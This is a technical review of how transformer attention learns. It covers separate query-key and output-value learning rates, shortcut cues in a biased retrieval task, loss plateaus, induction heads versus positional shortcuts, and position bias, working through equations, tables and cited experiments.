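Both equations contain the factor $1/(e^{\alpha\mu_{OV}} + M - 1)$, which is the probability that the model assigns to each wrong class. Learning slows in both circuits as this probability shrinks. The equation for $\mu_{QK}$ also has the factor $\mu_{OV}$, so attention cannot change until the output-value circuit has learned something. Its remaining factor is $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, so attention nearly stops changing when the class-specific tokens receive almost all of it.

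Because the error shrinks exponentially as $\mu_{OV}$ grows, $\mu_{OV}$ grows only as $\log t$. As long as attention is not close to saturation, $\mu_{QK}$ grows as $(\eta_{QK}/\eta_{OV})\log^2 t$. The square comes from dividing one equation by the other, which removes time and the error:

$$\frac{d\mu_{QK}}{d\mu_{OV}} = \rho\,\frac{M-1}{Mb}\,(1-\alpha)\,\mu_{OV}$$

Vashisht and Ramaswamy use this equation to derive bounds, but it also has an exact solution:

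$$\mu_{QK} + \frac{m}{n}\left(e^{\mu_{QK}} - 1\right) = \rho\,\frac{M-1}{2Mb}\,\mu_{OV}^2$$

The solution makes it possible to compare models at the same loss, which here equals $\ln(1 + (M-1)e^{-\alpha\mu_{OV}})$. With the sizes from their simulations ($m = 5$, $n = 50$, $M = 5$, $b = 50$) and a loss of 0.001, the numbers are:

| Ratio $\rho$ | $\mu_{OV}$ | $\mu_{QK}$ | Attention on class-specific tokens |
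|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 68 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 19 | 2.1 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 8.5 | 6.2 | 0.98 |

All three models predict equally well. At the lowest ratio, attention is barely above the uniform 0.09, and the output-value circuit compensates by being eight times as large as it is at the highest ratio. The paper's simulations show the same pattern, with attention near uniform at a ratio of 0.01 and close to 1 at a ratio of 100. Only the ratio appears in the exact solution, so doubling both learning rates would speed up training without changing any number in the table.

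### Tests on real text

Vashisht and Ramaswamy then used three datasets that mark the relevant words. SQuAD contains questions about text passages, with the answer marked in the passage. In the subject-verb agreement task, the model predicts whether a sentence needs a singular or a plural verb. HateXplain consists of social media posts in which annotators highlighted the words behind their judgment. The SQuAD model had six layers, and the models for the other two datasets had one each.

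The learning rate shared by all parameters was tuned first, and then only the query-key rate was multiplied. The table gives test scores before and after this change, averaged over five runs. The scores are accuracy for every dataset except SQuAD, which uses F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer.

| Dataset | Query-key multiplier | Test score | AC (%) | ACMC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
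| SQuAD | 20 | 56.1 → 56.9 | 12.7 → 43.0 | 12.6 → 41.5 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 100 | 92.4 → 93.4 | 41.7 → 76.9 | 40.4 → 74.5 |
| HateXplain | 30 | 55.7 → 56.9 | 0 → 43.5 | 0 → 30.3 |

Task scores hardly changed, and on HateXplain the gain was smaller than the variation between runs. Attention on the annotated words changed far more. Removing the most attended words also reduced the model's confidence more than before, though whether attention weights explain a prediction is a separate question.

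The change in AC looks large partly because AC counts how many examples cross the halfway mark. On SQuAD, the average share of attention on relevant tokens, combined across layers, rose only from 0.06 to 0.10. On HateXplain, the effect was also much smaller in deeper models, with AC rising from 4.5% to 9.9% with two layers and from 8.9% to 12.9% with four. Depth can't fully explain this, because the rise was large in the six-layer SQuAD model.

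These tests establish that a higher query-key rate sharpens attention, but they are weaker evidence that the *ratio* is what matters. The experiments on real text raised the query-key rate and never lowered the output-value rate instead. The main text gives AdamW as the optimizer for all three datasets, and under AdamW a rate 20 times higher makes the query and key parameters take steps about 20 times as large. Larger weights and sharper attention could follow from this directly, without the output-value circuit being slow. (For subject-verb agreement, the appendix names plain stochastic gradient descent instead, so even the optimizer is uncertain in that case.)

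Researchers also set separate learning rates for other reasons. *The Sharpness Disparity Principle in Transformers for Accelerating Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) tunes them by block type and reports a 1.92-fold speedup for a 1.1-billion-parameter language model. *Controlling changes to attention logits* (2025) uses them to keep training stable by controlling how much the logits change. Stability therefore limits how far one can raise the query-key rate, and Vashisht and Ramaswamy considered it when choosing their multipliers.

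### When the output layer learns first

Vashisht and Ramaswamy based their synthetic data on *Scan and Snap* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which analyzed the opposite case, where the output layer is assumed to learn much faster than attention. *Scan and Snap* also assumed very long sequences and left out position information. In its one-layer model, attention first scans the tokens and then almost stops changing.

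During the scan, class-specific tokens gain attention, and a token common to all classes loses it. The class-specific tokens also compete with each other. If $c$ and $c'$ are the attention shares of the most frequent class-specific token and another one, and the logit of the most frequent token has risen by $z$ from zero, then

$$\left(\frac{c}{c'}\right)^2 - 1 = \left[\left(\frac{c_0}{c_0'}\right)^2 - 1\right] e^{2z}$$

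where $c_0$ and $c_0'$ are the shares at the start. Suppose one token occurs twice as often as the other. It starts with twice the attention, has 4.8 times as much when $z = 1$ and 12.8 times as much when $z = 2$. Taken far enough, this would leave a single token with all the attention.

Training usually stops short of that because the output layer has little error left to correct. With $K$ possible next tokens, a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and an output learning rate $\eta$, the growth of the attention logits slows after about $2K\ln V/\eta$ steps. For $K = 10$, $V = 1{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.5$, that is about 276 steps. The logits keep growing after that, but so slowly that the attention pattern looks fixed. An output layer that learns faster reaches this point sooner and leaves attention spread over more tokens.

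Tian and colleagues confirmed the effect on synthetic data by measuring the entropy of attention over the class-specific tokens. Entropy fell when they raised the attention learning rate, and it rose with the output learning rate once that rate exceeded about twice the attention rate. The influence of the ratio of the two rates was therefore already visible in 2023, and the later work extends the finding to annotated text and to models in which the output layer has no head start.

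But the two papers measure different kinds of sharpness. In Vashisht and Ramaswamy's theorem, all class-specific tokens are equally frequent, so attention can shift from background tokens to class-specific ones without favoring any one of them. Tian and colleagues examine how many of the informative tokens keep receiving attention. This is more relevant to shortcuts, since a model may neglect one valid cue in favor of another.

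One of their side results concerns which cues a model attends to. When they used Adam instead of plain gradient descent, models trained at learning rates of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 (the same for both layers) ended up attending to different subsets of the class-specific tokens. Tian and colleagues do not explain this difference, and their theory does not cover Adam.

### Why attention starts late

Tian and colleagues assumed a fast output layer to simplify their proofs. Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, found that the output layer learns faster than attention even without this assumption. In their main task, the model must decide whether a string contains a particular symbol, without being told which one. A [CLS] token attends to the string through a single head, and the model has one attention logit and one output weight for each symbol.

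In a run with 50 symbols, both layers were trained together by gradient descent. The target symbol's output weight first grew larger than those of the other symbols. Attention then began to favor the target around step 31 and had almost saturated by step 127.

Chen and Luo found the same order in models with very small initial weights. In both cases, attention gets no useful gradient until the output layer treats the tokens differently. The factor $\mu_{OV}$ in Vashisht and Ramaswamy's theorem represents this dependence.

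Han and Ghoshdastidar also forced the layers to learn in a fixed order. They prove that a single gradient step on attention, starting from uniform weights, followed by any amount of output training fails for at least one target symbol. Training succeeds for every symbol if it begins with one step on the output layer, continues with one step on attention and ends with further output training. They tried the same plans on other tasks, averaging over 50 runs from random initial weights:

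| Training plan | Find the symbol (accuracy) | In-context bigrams (accuracy) | Single-location regression (test loss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both layers together | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Attention step, then output | 0.76 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Output step, attention step, then output | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

In the bigram task, the model predicts the next token from what followed the current token earlier in the sequence. In single-location regression, the retrieval task from Marion and colleagues, only one token is relevant, and its position varies. The order thus matters for retrieval too.

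Two other tasks fit this pattern less well. In the first, the model must determine whether the pairs "ab" and "ba" occur an even number of times in total. The output layer led only briefly on this task, and attention saturated first. In the second, the model must determine whether a string contains both of two symbols. Training attention alone reached an accuracy of 0.94, about the same as the three-phase plan at 0.93, while joint training reached 0.99. This model had four heads with random output weights, so some heads may have favored a target symbol from the start, which would have given attention a useful gradient.

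Query-key learning can start late and still be fast afterwards. The proof of the three-phase plan relies on a very large attention step, larger than about 21,000 for 50 symbols, a first output step of size 24 and a permitted error of 0.01. Such a large step works because the output layer already points attention in the right direction. If the output weights are still mostly random, a very high query-key rate could concentrate attention on tokens that happen to look useful, leaving weak gradients on the neglected tokens. The best ratio may therefore change during training. Vashisht and Ramaswamy also tried gradually increasing the query-key rate in their synthetic task, and this sharpened attention too.

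### What if the cue is unreliable?

The informative tokens in these theories are reliable. Class-specific tokens never occur in the wrong class, and every sequence contains enough of them to identify the answer, so more attention on them always helps. In the biased retrieval task of Govindarajan and colleagues, by contrast, the easy cue appears in only about half of the samples.

A faster query-key circuit would probably strengthen the shortcut in that setting. The cue gives attention a consistent direction early on, so a fast circuit would concentrate on it sooner and weaken the learning signal from everything else. But a faster circuit could also weaken the shortcut, because samples without the cue keep producing errors, and the circuit might adjust to these errors before attention concentrates on the cue. The equations cannot determine which outcome would occur because they allow attention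 to grow in only one direction.

Tian and colleagues note in their closing remarks that in a small dataset, a common token can look class-specific by chance, and attention will then favor it. If a token is equally likely in two classes and appears in three independent training sequences, the probability that all three belong to the same class is one in four. With ten sequences, it is one in 512. They therefore expect larger datasets to suppress such tokens. But a cue that really marks the answer in half of the samples would remain useful however large the dataset.

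As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have varied the query-key learning rate separately on biased data. The closest evidence comes from varying the whole network's learning rate. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports that higher rates made image classifiers rely less on misleading features. On the CIFAR image datasets, networks trained at low rates relied more on backgrounds, colors and textures, while those trained at high rates were more likely to use object outlines. This is some reason to doubt that faster learning always favors the easy cue. However, a higher shared rate leaves $\rho$ unchanged, and under gradient flow it would only make the same training run finish earlier. The benefit must therefore come from something gradient flow leaves out, such as the large individual steps, and it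 could well be absent when only the queries and keys learn faster.

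## Why does training take the easy cue first, and why does it stay with it?

Marion and colleagues study single-location regression, a retrieval task in which one token at a random position determines the output. Gradient descent provably finds the direction that marks this token. The biased retrieval task of Govindarajan and colleagues looks similar, but training often ends with a rule that works in only about half of the samples. Comparing the two tasks explains much of why the easy cue comes first. It is harder to explain why a model keeps the cue while it still gets many training samples wrong.

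### Learning a single reliable marker

With $N$ tokens of $d$ entries each and the relevant token at position $J$, the inputs are distributed as follows:

$$x_J \sim \mathcal N\!\left(\sqrt{d/2}\;k^\star,\ \gamma^2 I\right), \qquad x_j \sim \mathcal N(0, I)\ \text{ for } j \ne J$$

The output is $v^\star\cdot x_J$ plus noise. The predictor uses $k$ to find the token and $v$ to read it:

$$f(X) = \sum_j \operatorname{erf}(\lambda\, k\cdot x_j)\; v\cdot x_j$$

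The error function, erf, replaces the softmax and is an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. In one of the paper's experiments, $d = 400$ and $\lambda = 0.1$. If $k$ equals $k^\star$, the relevant token has a component of about 14 along $k$ and gets a weight of 0.95, while an ordinary token with a component of 1 gets a weight of 0.11. The ordinary tokens' contributions vary in sign and partly cancel.

The theorem assumes that $k^\star$ and $v^\star$ are perpendicular, and that at the start of training $k$ is perpendicular to $v^\star$, $v$ to $k^\star$, and $k$ to $v$. Training rescales both vectors to length 1 after every step. With small enough steps, $k$ and $v$ converge from almost every such start to $k^\star$ and $v^\star$ or to their negatives, which give the same predictions.

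Choosing such a start in practice would require knowing the answer, although random vectors in high dimensions come close to it. For unrestricted random starts, Marion and colleagues have experiments but no proof. The experiments also recovered both directions, but consistently only when $\lambda$ decreased during training. The reading vector $v$ aligned much faster than $k$, which agrees with other evidence that the output side learns first. Because $k$ has a fixed length and $\lambda$ is set by hand, the theorem covers only the direction of attention, and mutual growth cannot occur in this model.

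Duranthon, Marion and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention*, restore the softmax and let the sequence length vary. They prove that a softmax layer can reach the lowest error possible for the task, and that linear attention cannot. If the relevant token's mean is shifted by $\sqrt\nu$ along the marker direction, a token's best logit is $\sqrt\nu$ times its projection on that direction. Each attention weight then equals the probability, given the input, that this token is the relevant one, so the best attention concentrates on a token only as far as the input identifies it as relevant. The proof covers what the layer can represent, and the claim that training reaches this optimum rests partly on simulations. With limited training data, softmax attention falls short of the optimum but still beats linear attention.

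Truong (2026), in *Asymptotic Signal Subspace Recovery in Softmax Attention Models*, claims that a softmax query trained on fresh random samples converges to the marker direction or its opposite. Truong describes a feedback loop in which better alignment puts more attention on the marked tokens, which further improves alignment. The training objective depends only on the length of the layer's output and uses no correct answers. The loop therefore favors a direction in which some tokens share a mean, whether or not that direction identifies an answer.

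### A shifted mean and a larger spread

In all three papers, the marker is a shifted mean, at least in the main version of the task. The bias vector $b$ marks an answer in the same way, because the real-valued part of every biased answer lies close to $b$. These results therefore show how readily attention learns the kind of cue the shortcut relies on.

In the toy task, each token has ten real-valued entries and ten entries that encode its class as a single 1 among zeros (a one-hot code). The model has to output the class of the answer token. In unbiased samples, the real-valued part of the answer has mean zero, like that of every other token, so the general rule has to rely on its different covariance matrix, $\Sigma$. With the $\Sigma$ that Govindarajan and colleagues construct, the squared length of this part averages about 100, compared with 10 for an ordinary token. This makes it about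 three times as long as the same part of its neighbors, but it is equally likely to point in either of two opposite directions.

### Where the first update points

The following calculation applies the earlier gradient formulas to the toy task, at first without layer normalization. It is not in the QUEST paper. Suppose attention is uniform over $N$ tokens and the output-value circuit has just begun to read the class entries, so that more weight on a token slightly raises the score of its class.

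Extra weight on the answer token lowers the loss, by an amount $\kappa$ per unit of weight. Any other token has a random class. With ten classes, extra weight on it helps in one case out of ten and does a ninth as much harm in each of the other nine, so its average effect is zero. The direction in which a change of the effective attention direction $w$ lowers the loss fastest is then

$$p = \frac{\kappa}{\sqrt d\,N}\left(1-\frac1N\right)\bigl(\mathbb E[x_J] - \mathbb E[x_{\text{other}}]\bigr)$$

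Only the difference between the average answer and the average other token remains. The class entries have the same average in both, so they cancel. The real-valued part averages $b$ over the biased answers and zero over the unbiased ones, because the unbiased answers pull $w$ in opposite directions equally. With half of the samples biased, the difference is $b/2$.

The actual update multiplies $p$ by a matrix that depends on the initial weights. This matrix turns the update somewhat away from $p$, but random weights don't systematically turn it toward any other direction. The learned position vectors add another component, because answers occur most often near position 10.

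All of this requires $\kappa$ to be positive, so the output side must already have learned something. The "first update" of $w$ therefore means the first update once $\kappa$ is positive, not the first training step. Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026) derive the same order for a related model in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*.

The cancellation among unbiased samples ends as soon as $w$ has some length. For small $w$ and a long sequence, their average contribution to $p$ is approximately proportional to

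$$(\Sigma - I)\,w$$

An unbiased answer that happens to point along $w$ gets more attention, and so a larger gradient, than one that points the other way. The net effect is to push $w$ further in its current direction. Since $b$ is drawn from the same distribution as the unbiased answers, it tends to lie along the directions in which they vary most. Their variance along $b$ is typically about 20, compared with 1 for ordinary tokens. So the unbiased samples initially strengthen the shortcut that they ought to correct.

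This may also help explain why models with the shortcut get 20% to 40% of the test samples right when chance is 10%. A direction along $b$ picks out the unbiased answers that point far enough the same way. Govindarajan and colleagues instead attribute the result to such models combining the bias vector with the answer's likely position. The two explanations are compatible.

### A weaker signal in the length of a token

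Layer normalization can let a single direction learn to find unbiased answers even when they average to zero. It subtracts the mean of a token vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, so a long vector shrinks more than a short one.

An ordinary token's squared entries add up to about 11 (10 from the real-valued part and 1 from the class code), or 0.55 per entry over 20 entries. Ignoring the subtraction of the mean, normalization turns the 1 in the class code into $1/\sqrt{0.55} = 1.35$. For a typical answer, the squares add up to about 101, and the 1 becomes 0.44. A direction that gives the class entries negative scores therefore tends to favor the answer. The smaller class entry is available as a marker in biased samples too, because $b$ is typically about as long as an unbiased answer.

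The difference in the shrunken class entries is a much weaker signal than $b$, though. After normalization, the average biased answer has a length of about 4.4. Half of the samples are biased, so it contributes a vector of length about 2.2 to the first update. The difference in the class entries contributes one of length 0.2, roughly a tenth as much. This signal is also noisy. Subtracting the mean makes a token's entries add up to zero, so the sum of its class entries also depends on its random real-valued entries. That sum averages about 0.7 for ordinary tokens and 0.2 for answers, but its standard deviation among ordinary tokens is 2.2.

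Training can make the signal cleaner by using the position vectors to add the same sizable vector to every token. Normalization then shrinks this vector most in the longest token, so $w$ can score tokens against it. But the model has to learn this vector first, whereas $b$ is usable from the start.

The paper does not make clear whether the keys read the normalized input. The listing in its appendix stores the normalized input in one variable but computes queries, keys and values from the unnormalized one. If the experiments used the listing as written, standard attention could not implement the general rule, because an unbiased answer would score below a typical ordinary token about half the time, whatever the direction of $w$. Standard attention did solve the task in some runs, so the experiments probably followed the usual implementation, in which keys read the normalized input.

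### Why the unsolved half does not correct the shortcut

Once the model has learned the shortcut, it learns little more from the biased samples. In the earlier example with one useful value, the gradient on the answer's logit has size $a(1-a)$, where $a$ is the answer's attention weight, so it falls from 0.25 at $a = 0.5$ to about 0.01 at $a = 0.99$. The resulting change in $a$ shrinks with the square of this factor, because the softmax applies the factor again when it converts logits to weights. The prediction error is also nearly zero by then.

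A long $w$ also weakens the signal from the unbiased samples, which should otherwise take over training and favor the general rule. Suppose there are 20 normalized tokens, and $w$ points along $b$ and is long enough to give a biased answer a logit of 13. The logits of ordinary tokens then vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 4, and the highest is typically around 7.5. In an unbiased sample, whichever token happens to have the highest logit therefore receives about 80% of the attention. The table compares typical cases, with the usefulness of the answer's value held at 1.

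| Situation | Weight on the answer | Size of the gradient on its logit |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights at the start | 0.05 | 0.048 |
| Biased sample, shortcut learned | 0.996 | 0.004 |
| Unbiased sample, answer neither along $b$ nor against it | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |

The gradient from the unbiased answer has shrunk to about a hundredth of its initial size. Answers that point away from $b$ have even smaller gradients. Answers that point along $b$ keep a usable gradient, but they pull $w$ in a direction it already has.

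This explanation is incomplete, because half of the training data still has a high loss and some gradients in the unbiased samples are large. If an arbitrary token with 80% of the attention leads to a confident wrong answer, training lowers its logit. Such tokens differ from sample to sample and have little in common except that they score high along $w$. The combined updates therefore mainly shorten $w$, which makes attention less sharp without directing it towards the length signal.

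The later layers can reduce even this pressure. If they learn to spread their prediction evenly over the ten classes whenever $b$ is absent, the loss on an unbiased sample settles at $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$, whichever token the model attends to. The output then depends less on the attended token, so the gradient that reaches the queries and keys weakens again. This is a conjecture about the toy model. Comparing the model's confidence on biased and unbiased samples would be a simple check.

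AdamW also complicates any explanation based on weak gradients, because its steps stay about the same size even if all gradients shrink a hundredfold. Weak gradients can hold the model in place only if their direction also varies from batch to batch. That is plausible with a batch size of 32, where about 16 samples are unbiased and the model gives the answer almost no weight in most of those, but it is not established.

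It is unclear whether the toy models would keep using the shortcut or eventually abandon it if they were trained for longer. They were trained for 50 epochs, and their final accuracies are not enough to tell. In other tasks, models do abandon shortcuts later in training, depending on the training data.

### Partial solutions on a loss plateau

A slow phase would fit the results in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025), which reports that when small transformers were trained on algorithmic tasks, the loss stayed almost flat for a long time, then dropped suddenly. In the main task, the model reads 16 numbers and outputs the first number, followed by the sum of each neighboring pair, modulo 17. During the plateau, it copied the first number correctly but failed on the sums. In multi-digit addition, the model learned the leading digit first, and in a permutation task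 it copied the right elements in the wrong order.

Gopalani and Hu measured the share of attention on the positions needed for each output and found that it began to rise before the loss fell. The share was already climbing between steps 50 and 150, while the loss barely moved, and it rose from near 0 to near 0.8 over the whole run. A flat loss is therefore poor evidence that a model's attention has stopped changing.

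Multiplying the attention scores at the correct positions by 10 from the start of training shortened the plateau, while multiplying them by 0.2 or 0.5 lengthened it. The plateau disappeared when the query and key matrices, embeddings, and pre-attention normalization were copied from a trained model and held fixed while the remaining layers trained from scratch. Starting with the trained feed-forward layer, or with the trained embeddings and output layer, did not remove it. These results are strong evidence that learning where to attend is the bottleneck in these tasks.

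The paper leaves open why attention learns slowly, but its choice of model narrows the possible causes. The main experiments used linear attention, which has no softmax and so cannot lose its gradient through saturation, yet the plateau still appeared. The plateau was longer with softmax attention, which suggests that saturation prolongs a delay that has another cause.

These models did move past their partial solutions, and two differences from the biased retrieval task may explain why. First, copying the first number solves one output position in every sequence but gives no information about how to compute the others, whereas the shortcut in the retrieval task uses the same attention direction that the general rule needs. Second, Gopalani and Hu drew new training data at every step, so their models could not memorize samples.

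### When attention settles on noise

*On the Optimization and Generalization of Two-Layer Transformers with Sign Gradient Descent* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that attention can settle on the wrong token while the training loss goes to zero. Sign gradient descent uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so every parameter moves by the same amount at each step. It is a simple stand-in for Adam, so the result is relevant to the toy task.

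Each input in their model has two tokens. One is a signal vector whose sign gives the class, and the other is random noise. The model has a softmax attention layer with separate query and key matrices, followed by a fixed linear layer. Training goes through four stages:

1. The values begin to respond to the noise in the training samples.
2. The queries' and keys' responses to the noise take on the same sign and grow together. In a simulation with 2,000 pairs of a neuron and a sample, 1,035 pairs had matching signs at the start and 1,967 after ten steps.
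3. The summed responses to noise determine the sign of the queries' and keys' responses to the signal.
4. The attention that noise tokens pay to the signal decays exponentially.

Eventually, all attention in the training samples goes to the noise token. The training loss falls exponentially fast, while the test loss stays high.

Each training step changes the model's response to noise more than its response to the signal because the noise has more nonzero entries. The signal has a single nonzero entry of size 1, so a step of size $\eta$ changes the model's response to it by $\eta$. The response to a noise vector changes by $\eta$ times the sum of the absolute values of its entries, which is large under the theorem's assumptions. A bias vector with ten sizable entries would have a similar advantage over a weak signal under updates of this kind.

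In experiments on noisy images of handwritten digits, Adam also had a high test loss, and plain gradient descent generalized better at every noise level. Li and colleagues conclude that sign descent and Adam need cleaner data. This conclusion is broader than the theorem, which assumes two tokens, sparse and strong noise, and classes that a linear rule can separate. A high test loss can also come from a few confident errors rather than many wrong classifications.

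The result concerns memorization, since each noise vector belongs to one training sample and lets the model fit only that sample. The bias vector, by contrast, appears in half of the data and would remain useful in an unlimited stream of new samples. The theorem also doesn't cover a model that keeps failing on half of its training set, because the training loss in the theorem goes to zero. It does show that Adam-like updates can favor a misleading token over a reliable one from the first steps.

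### One attention pattern after another

Yüksel and colleagues studied a task in which a model can learn more attention patterns after the easiest one. The next token depends on the last 12 tokens, which are divided into three groups of four that differ in how strongly they influence it. A one-layer transformer with three heads learned the groups in order, from most to least influential.

At step 60, all three heads attended mainly to the most important group. By step 300, one head had moved to the second group, and by step 1,000 each head had its own group. The first phase is competitive because the heads all learn the same pattern. In the later, cooperative phase, the values of the other heads change to cancel the errors that one head causes as it moves away.

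The theory is based on gradient flow on the exact expected loss of a simplified regression task in which each group is a single position. If the heads start out identical, they all converge to the most important position, where the softmax factor is zero and their attention stops changing. A head can leave only if it starts slightly off that point. Yüksel and colleagues prove that it then moves to the second position if its starting values meet further conditions. Consistent with the theory, when the attention weights of all heads started at exactly zero in simulations, the model learned the first pattern and then made no further progress.

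Models trained on smaller datasets went through fewer stages. One trained on 600 samples put almost all of its attention on the first two groups, even after it had begun to fit noise.

Differences in importance alone can produce a fixed order of learning, even without a misleading cue. When Yüksel and colleagues made all groups equally important, the model still learned one pattern first, by chance, and then learned the other two together. In the biased retrieval task, $b$ has the advantage of a much larger first update. A model with several heads can keep one on the first pattern while another learns the next, but the QUEST toy model has a single head, so it can learn the general rule only by changing the same $w$ that already finds the biased answers.

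## Which training data lead to a shortcut, and which to the general rule?

In the QUEST toy task, the easy cue occurs in about half of the training samples. Whether a model learns the shortcut could depend on this share, on how varied the cue is, or on how often the cue points to a wrong answer. Experiments on other tasks have varied these properties, and balanced data did not give better results in all of them.

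### Copying by position or by content

In *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to copy a token. Each sequence contains a special trigger token twice, and the same answer token follows it each time. The model reads the sequence up to the second trigger and must predict the next token. In training, the number of filler tokens before the first trigger, $\ell$, always equals the number between the first answer token and the second trigger. The second trigger is therefore at position $T = 2\ell + 3$, and the first answer token is at position $\ell + 2 = (T+1)/2$.

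Because of this regularity, two rules solve the training task. A model can copy the token at the midpoint of the sequence, which is a positional shortcut. Or it can find the earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token after it. Researchers call an attention head that does this an induction head.

Here is a small example with # as the trigger and x as the answer:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
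|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training sequence | c | a | d | # | x | b | a | c | # |
| Test sequence | c | # | x | a | d | b | a | c | # |

In the training sequence, $\ell = 3$ and both rules copy x from position 5. In the test sequence, the first trigger has moved but the midpoint is still position 5, so the positional shortcut copies d. The induction head copies the token that comes after a #, which is x at position 3. It would copy x wherever the first trigger stood, because it doesn't use distances.

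An induction head normally takes two layers, because one layer has to add information to each token about what came before it. Kawata and colleagues write this information into the input, so a single layer can do the matching. They also merge the query and key matrices into one and train with just two large gradient steps, starting from zero, one on the value matrix and one on the merged matrix.

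After these steps, the query-key matrix contains two kinds of links. A position link connects one position of the second trigger to one position of the answer, such as 9 to 5. A matching link connects a trigger to the token that follows it. If $q_\ell$ is the probability of length $\ell$ in training and $N$ is the number of possible triggers, the links have these strengths, up to a common factor and some cross terms:

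$$\text{position link: } \frac{q_\ell}{T(\ell)} \qquad\qquad \text{matching link: } \frac1N \sum_\ell \frac{q_\ell}{T(\ell)}$$

The factor $1/T$ appears because attention starts out uniform, so each token in a longer sequence has less weight and gets a smaller gradient. A training sequence of any length strengthens the matching link of its trigger, but it strengthens only the position link for its own length. In the test sequence above, the wrong and the right token get the following scores:

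| Lengths in training | Triggers | Position 5 (wrong) | Position 3 (right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 only | 1 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| 3 only | 2 | 0.111 | 0.056 |
| 3 to 8, equally often | 1 | 0.019 | 0.076 |
| 3 to 8, equally often | 2 | 0.019 | 0.038 |

The learning rate multiplies these scores by a large number, so the softmax gives nearly all attention to the higher score. With two triggers, the model uses the shortcut if it was trained on only one length and the induction head if it was trained on six. Kawata and colleagues plotted the learned matrix for both cases and found the same reversal.

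Their measure of diversity, the max-sum ratio, compares the strongest position link with the sum of all of them:

$$R = \frac{\max_\ell\, q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell}$$

(Using $\ell$ in place of $T$ changes the ratio by at most a constant factor.) A lower ratio means more diversity. A single length gives $R = 1$, and the six lengths from 3 to 8 give 0.27. The six lengths from 10 to 15 give 0.20, because their weights $1/\ell$ are closer to equal.

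The theorem gives two thresholds for $R$, both proportional to $1/N$. The trained model copies correctly for any pair of distances that fits into the context if $R$ is below the lower threshold, and fails on at least some sequences if $R$ is above the upper one. More triggers make the induction head harder to learn, because each trigger needs its own matching link while all triggers share the position links. The proof uses the exact expected loss and assumes lengths of at least 4 and a vocabulary much larger than the number of triggers. A second theorem gives the same transition for a finite but large training set.

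Training on diverse sequence lengths divides the learning signal for the midpoint shortcut among many separate links, but leaves the signal for matching intact. It doesn't expose errors in the shortcut, which is correct on every training sequence regardless of length.

How one adds diversity also matters. Suppose there are four triggers and the ratio has to fall to 1/4. If all lengths from 1 upwards are equally likely, they have to extend to 31. If the probability rises in proportion to the length, lengths 1 to 4 are enough, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The average squared length, which stands for the cost of computing attention, is 336 in the first case and 10 in the second. Kawata and colleagues prove that such a linear distribution is the cheapest one that meets this target. (These short lengths only illustrate the ratio, since the main theorem excludes lengths below 4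 and leaves the constants in its thresholds open.)

Two gradient steps can't show whether longer training would replace one rule with the other. Kawata and colleagues therefore also trained a three-layer transformer with separate query and key matrices, using AdamW on all parameters at once. Accuracy on sequences with changed distances again rose as the range of training lengths widened, and the model copied the midpoint token less often. The transition was more gradual than in the one-layer model.

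The QUEST toy task resembles a dataset with only one length, because all biased samples share one bias vector $b$. The first update of the effective attention direction depends on the average biased answer. If the biased samples used 25 independent bias vectors instead of one, this average would typically be about a fifth as long. With a new vector for every sample, biased and unbiased answers would have almost the same distribution, so there would be no shortcut to learn. Varying the number of bias vectors would test whether diversity helps in this task too.

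### Position bias from the data and from the architecture

A preference for certain positions can also come from the architecture. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, separated the two sources with a retrieval task that Gautam Reddy designed. The input is eight items, each followed by its label, and then a query item. Each item is a noisy version of its class center. The model must output the label of an item from the query's class. The test uses new classes, so the model must read the label from the input instead of relying on memorized classes.

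To measure position bias, Wu and colleagues put the same item vector at two positions, such as the first and the middle. In one version of the test the correct label follows the first position, and in the other it follows the middle one. If the model is more accurate in the first version, it is biased toward the first position.

The first experiment used training data in which the position of the matching item was random, so any remaining bias had to come from the architecture. The models used a causal mask, as most language models do, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. They were still biased toward the beginning of the sequence, and the bias was stronger in models with more layers.

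A calculation with three tokens shows why. Suppose every token spreads its attention equally over itself and all earlier tokens. After one layer, the first token makes up a third of the last token's vector and half of the second token's. In the next layer, the last token also receives the first token's content through the second, so the first token's share of the last vector rises to 61% after two layers and 79% after three. Wu and colleagues prove that this share approaches 100% with depth even if attention is unequal, provided that the weights stay bounded. Their model leaves out residual connections, which carry each token's own vector past the attention step and would slow this process.

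Position encodings, which give the network each token's position, can counteract the preference for the beginning. A decay mask lowers each logit in proportion to the distance between the two tokens. Rotary encoding (RoPE) rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position, which also tends to favor nearby tokens. Both reduced the preference, the decay mask more strongly. With the decay used in the experiments, the theory predicts that each additional layer moves the most influential position about 0.8 tokens further back.

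Then they biased the training data. The table shows which positions the two-layer models came to favor.

| Matching item in training | Causal mask, no position encoding | With sinusoidal encoding or RoPE |
|---|---|---|
| First | Beginning | Beginning |
| Middle | Beginning | Middle |
| Last | Beginning | End |
| First or last, equally often | Beginning | Both ends |

With a position encoding, the preference followed the data, whether or not the model had a causal mask. Without one, the causal mask allowed the models to learn only a preference for the beginning. (A model with neither a mask nor an encoding treats its input as an unordered set, so it can't even tell which label belongs to which item.)

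The last row also shows a known weakness of language models, which often use information at the start and end of a long text better than information in the middle. In these experiments, it appeared only when the training answers were at both ends of the text. Wu and colleagues leave open whether natural text has a similar bias.

The control over positions may have been imperfect, because the listed settings repeat each class four times in a sequence. A query assigned to the first item's class could therefore also match later items. This would weaken the intended bias, which makes it more notable that the models still learned it.

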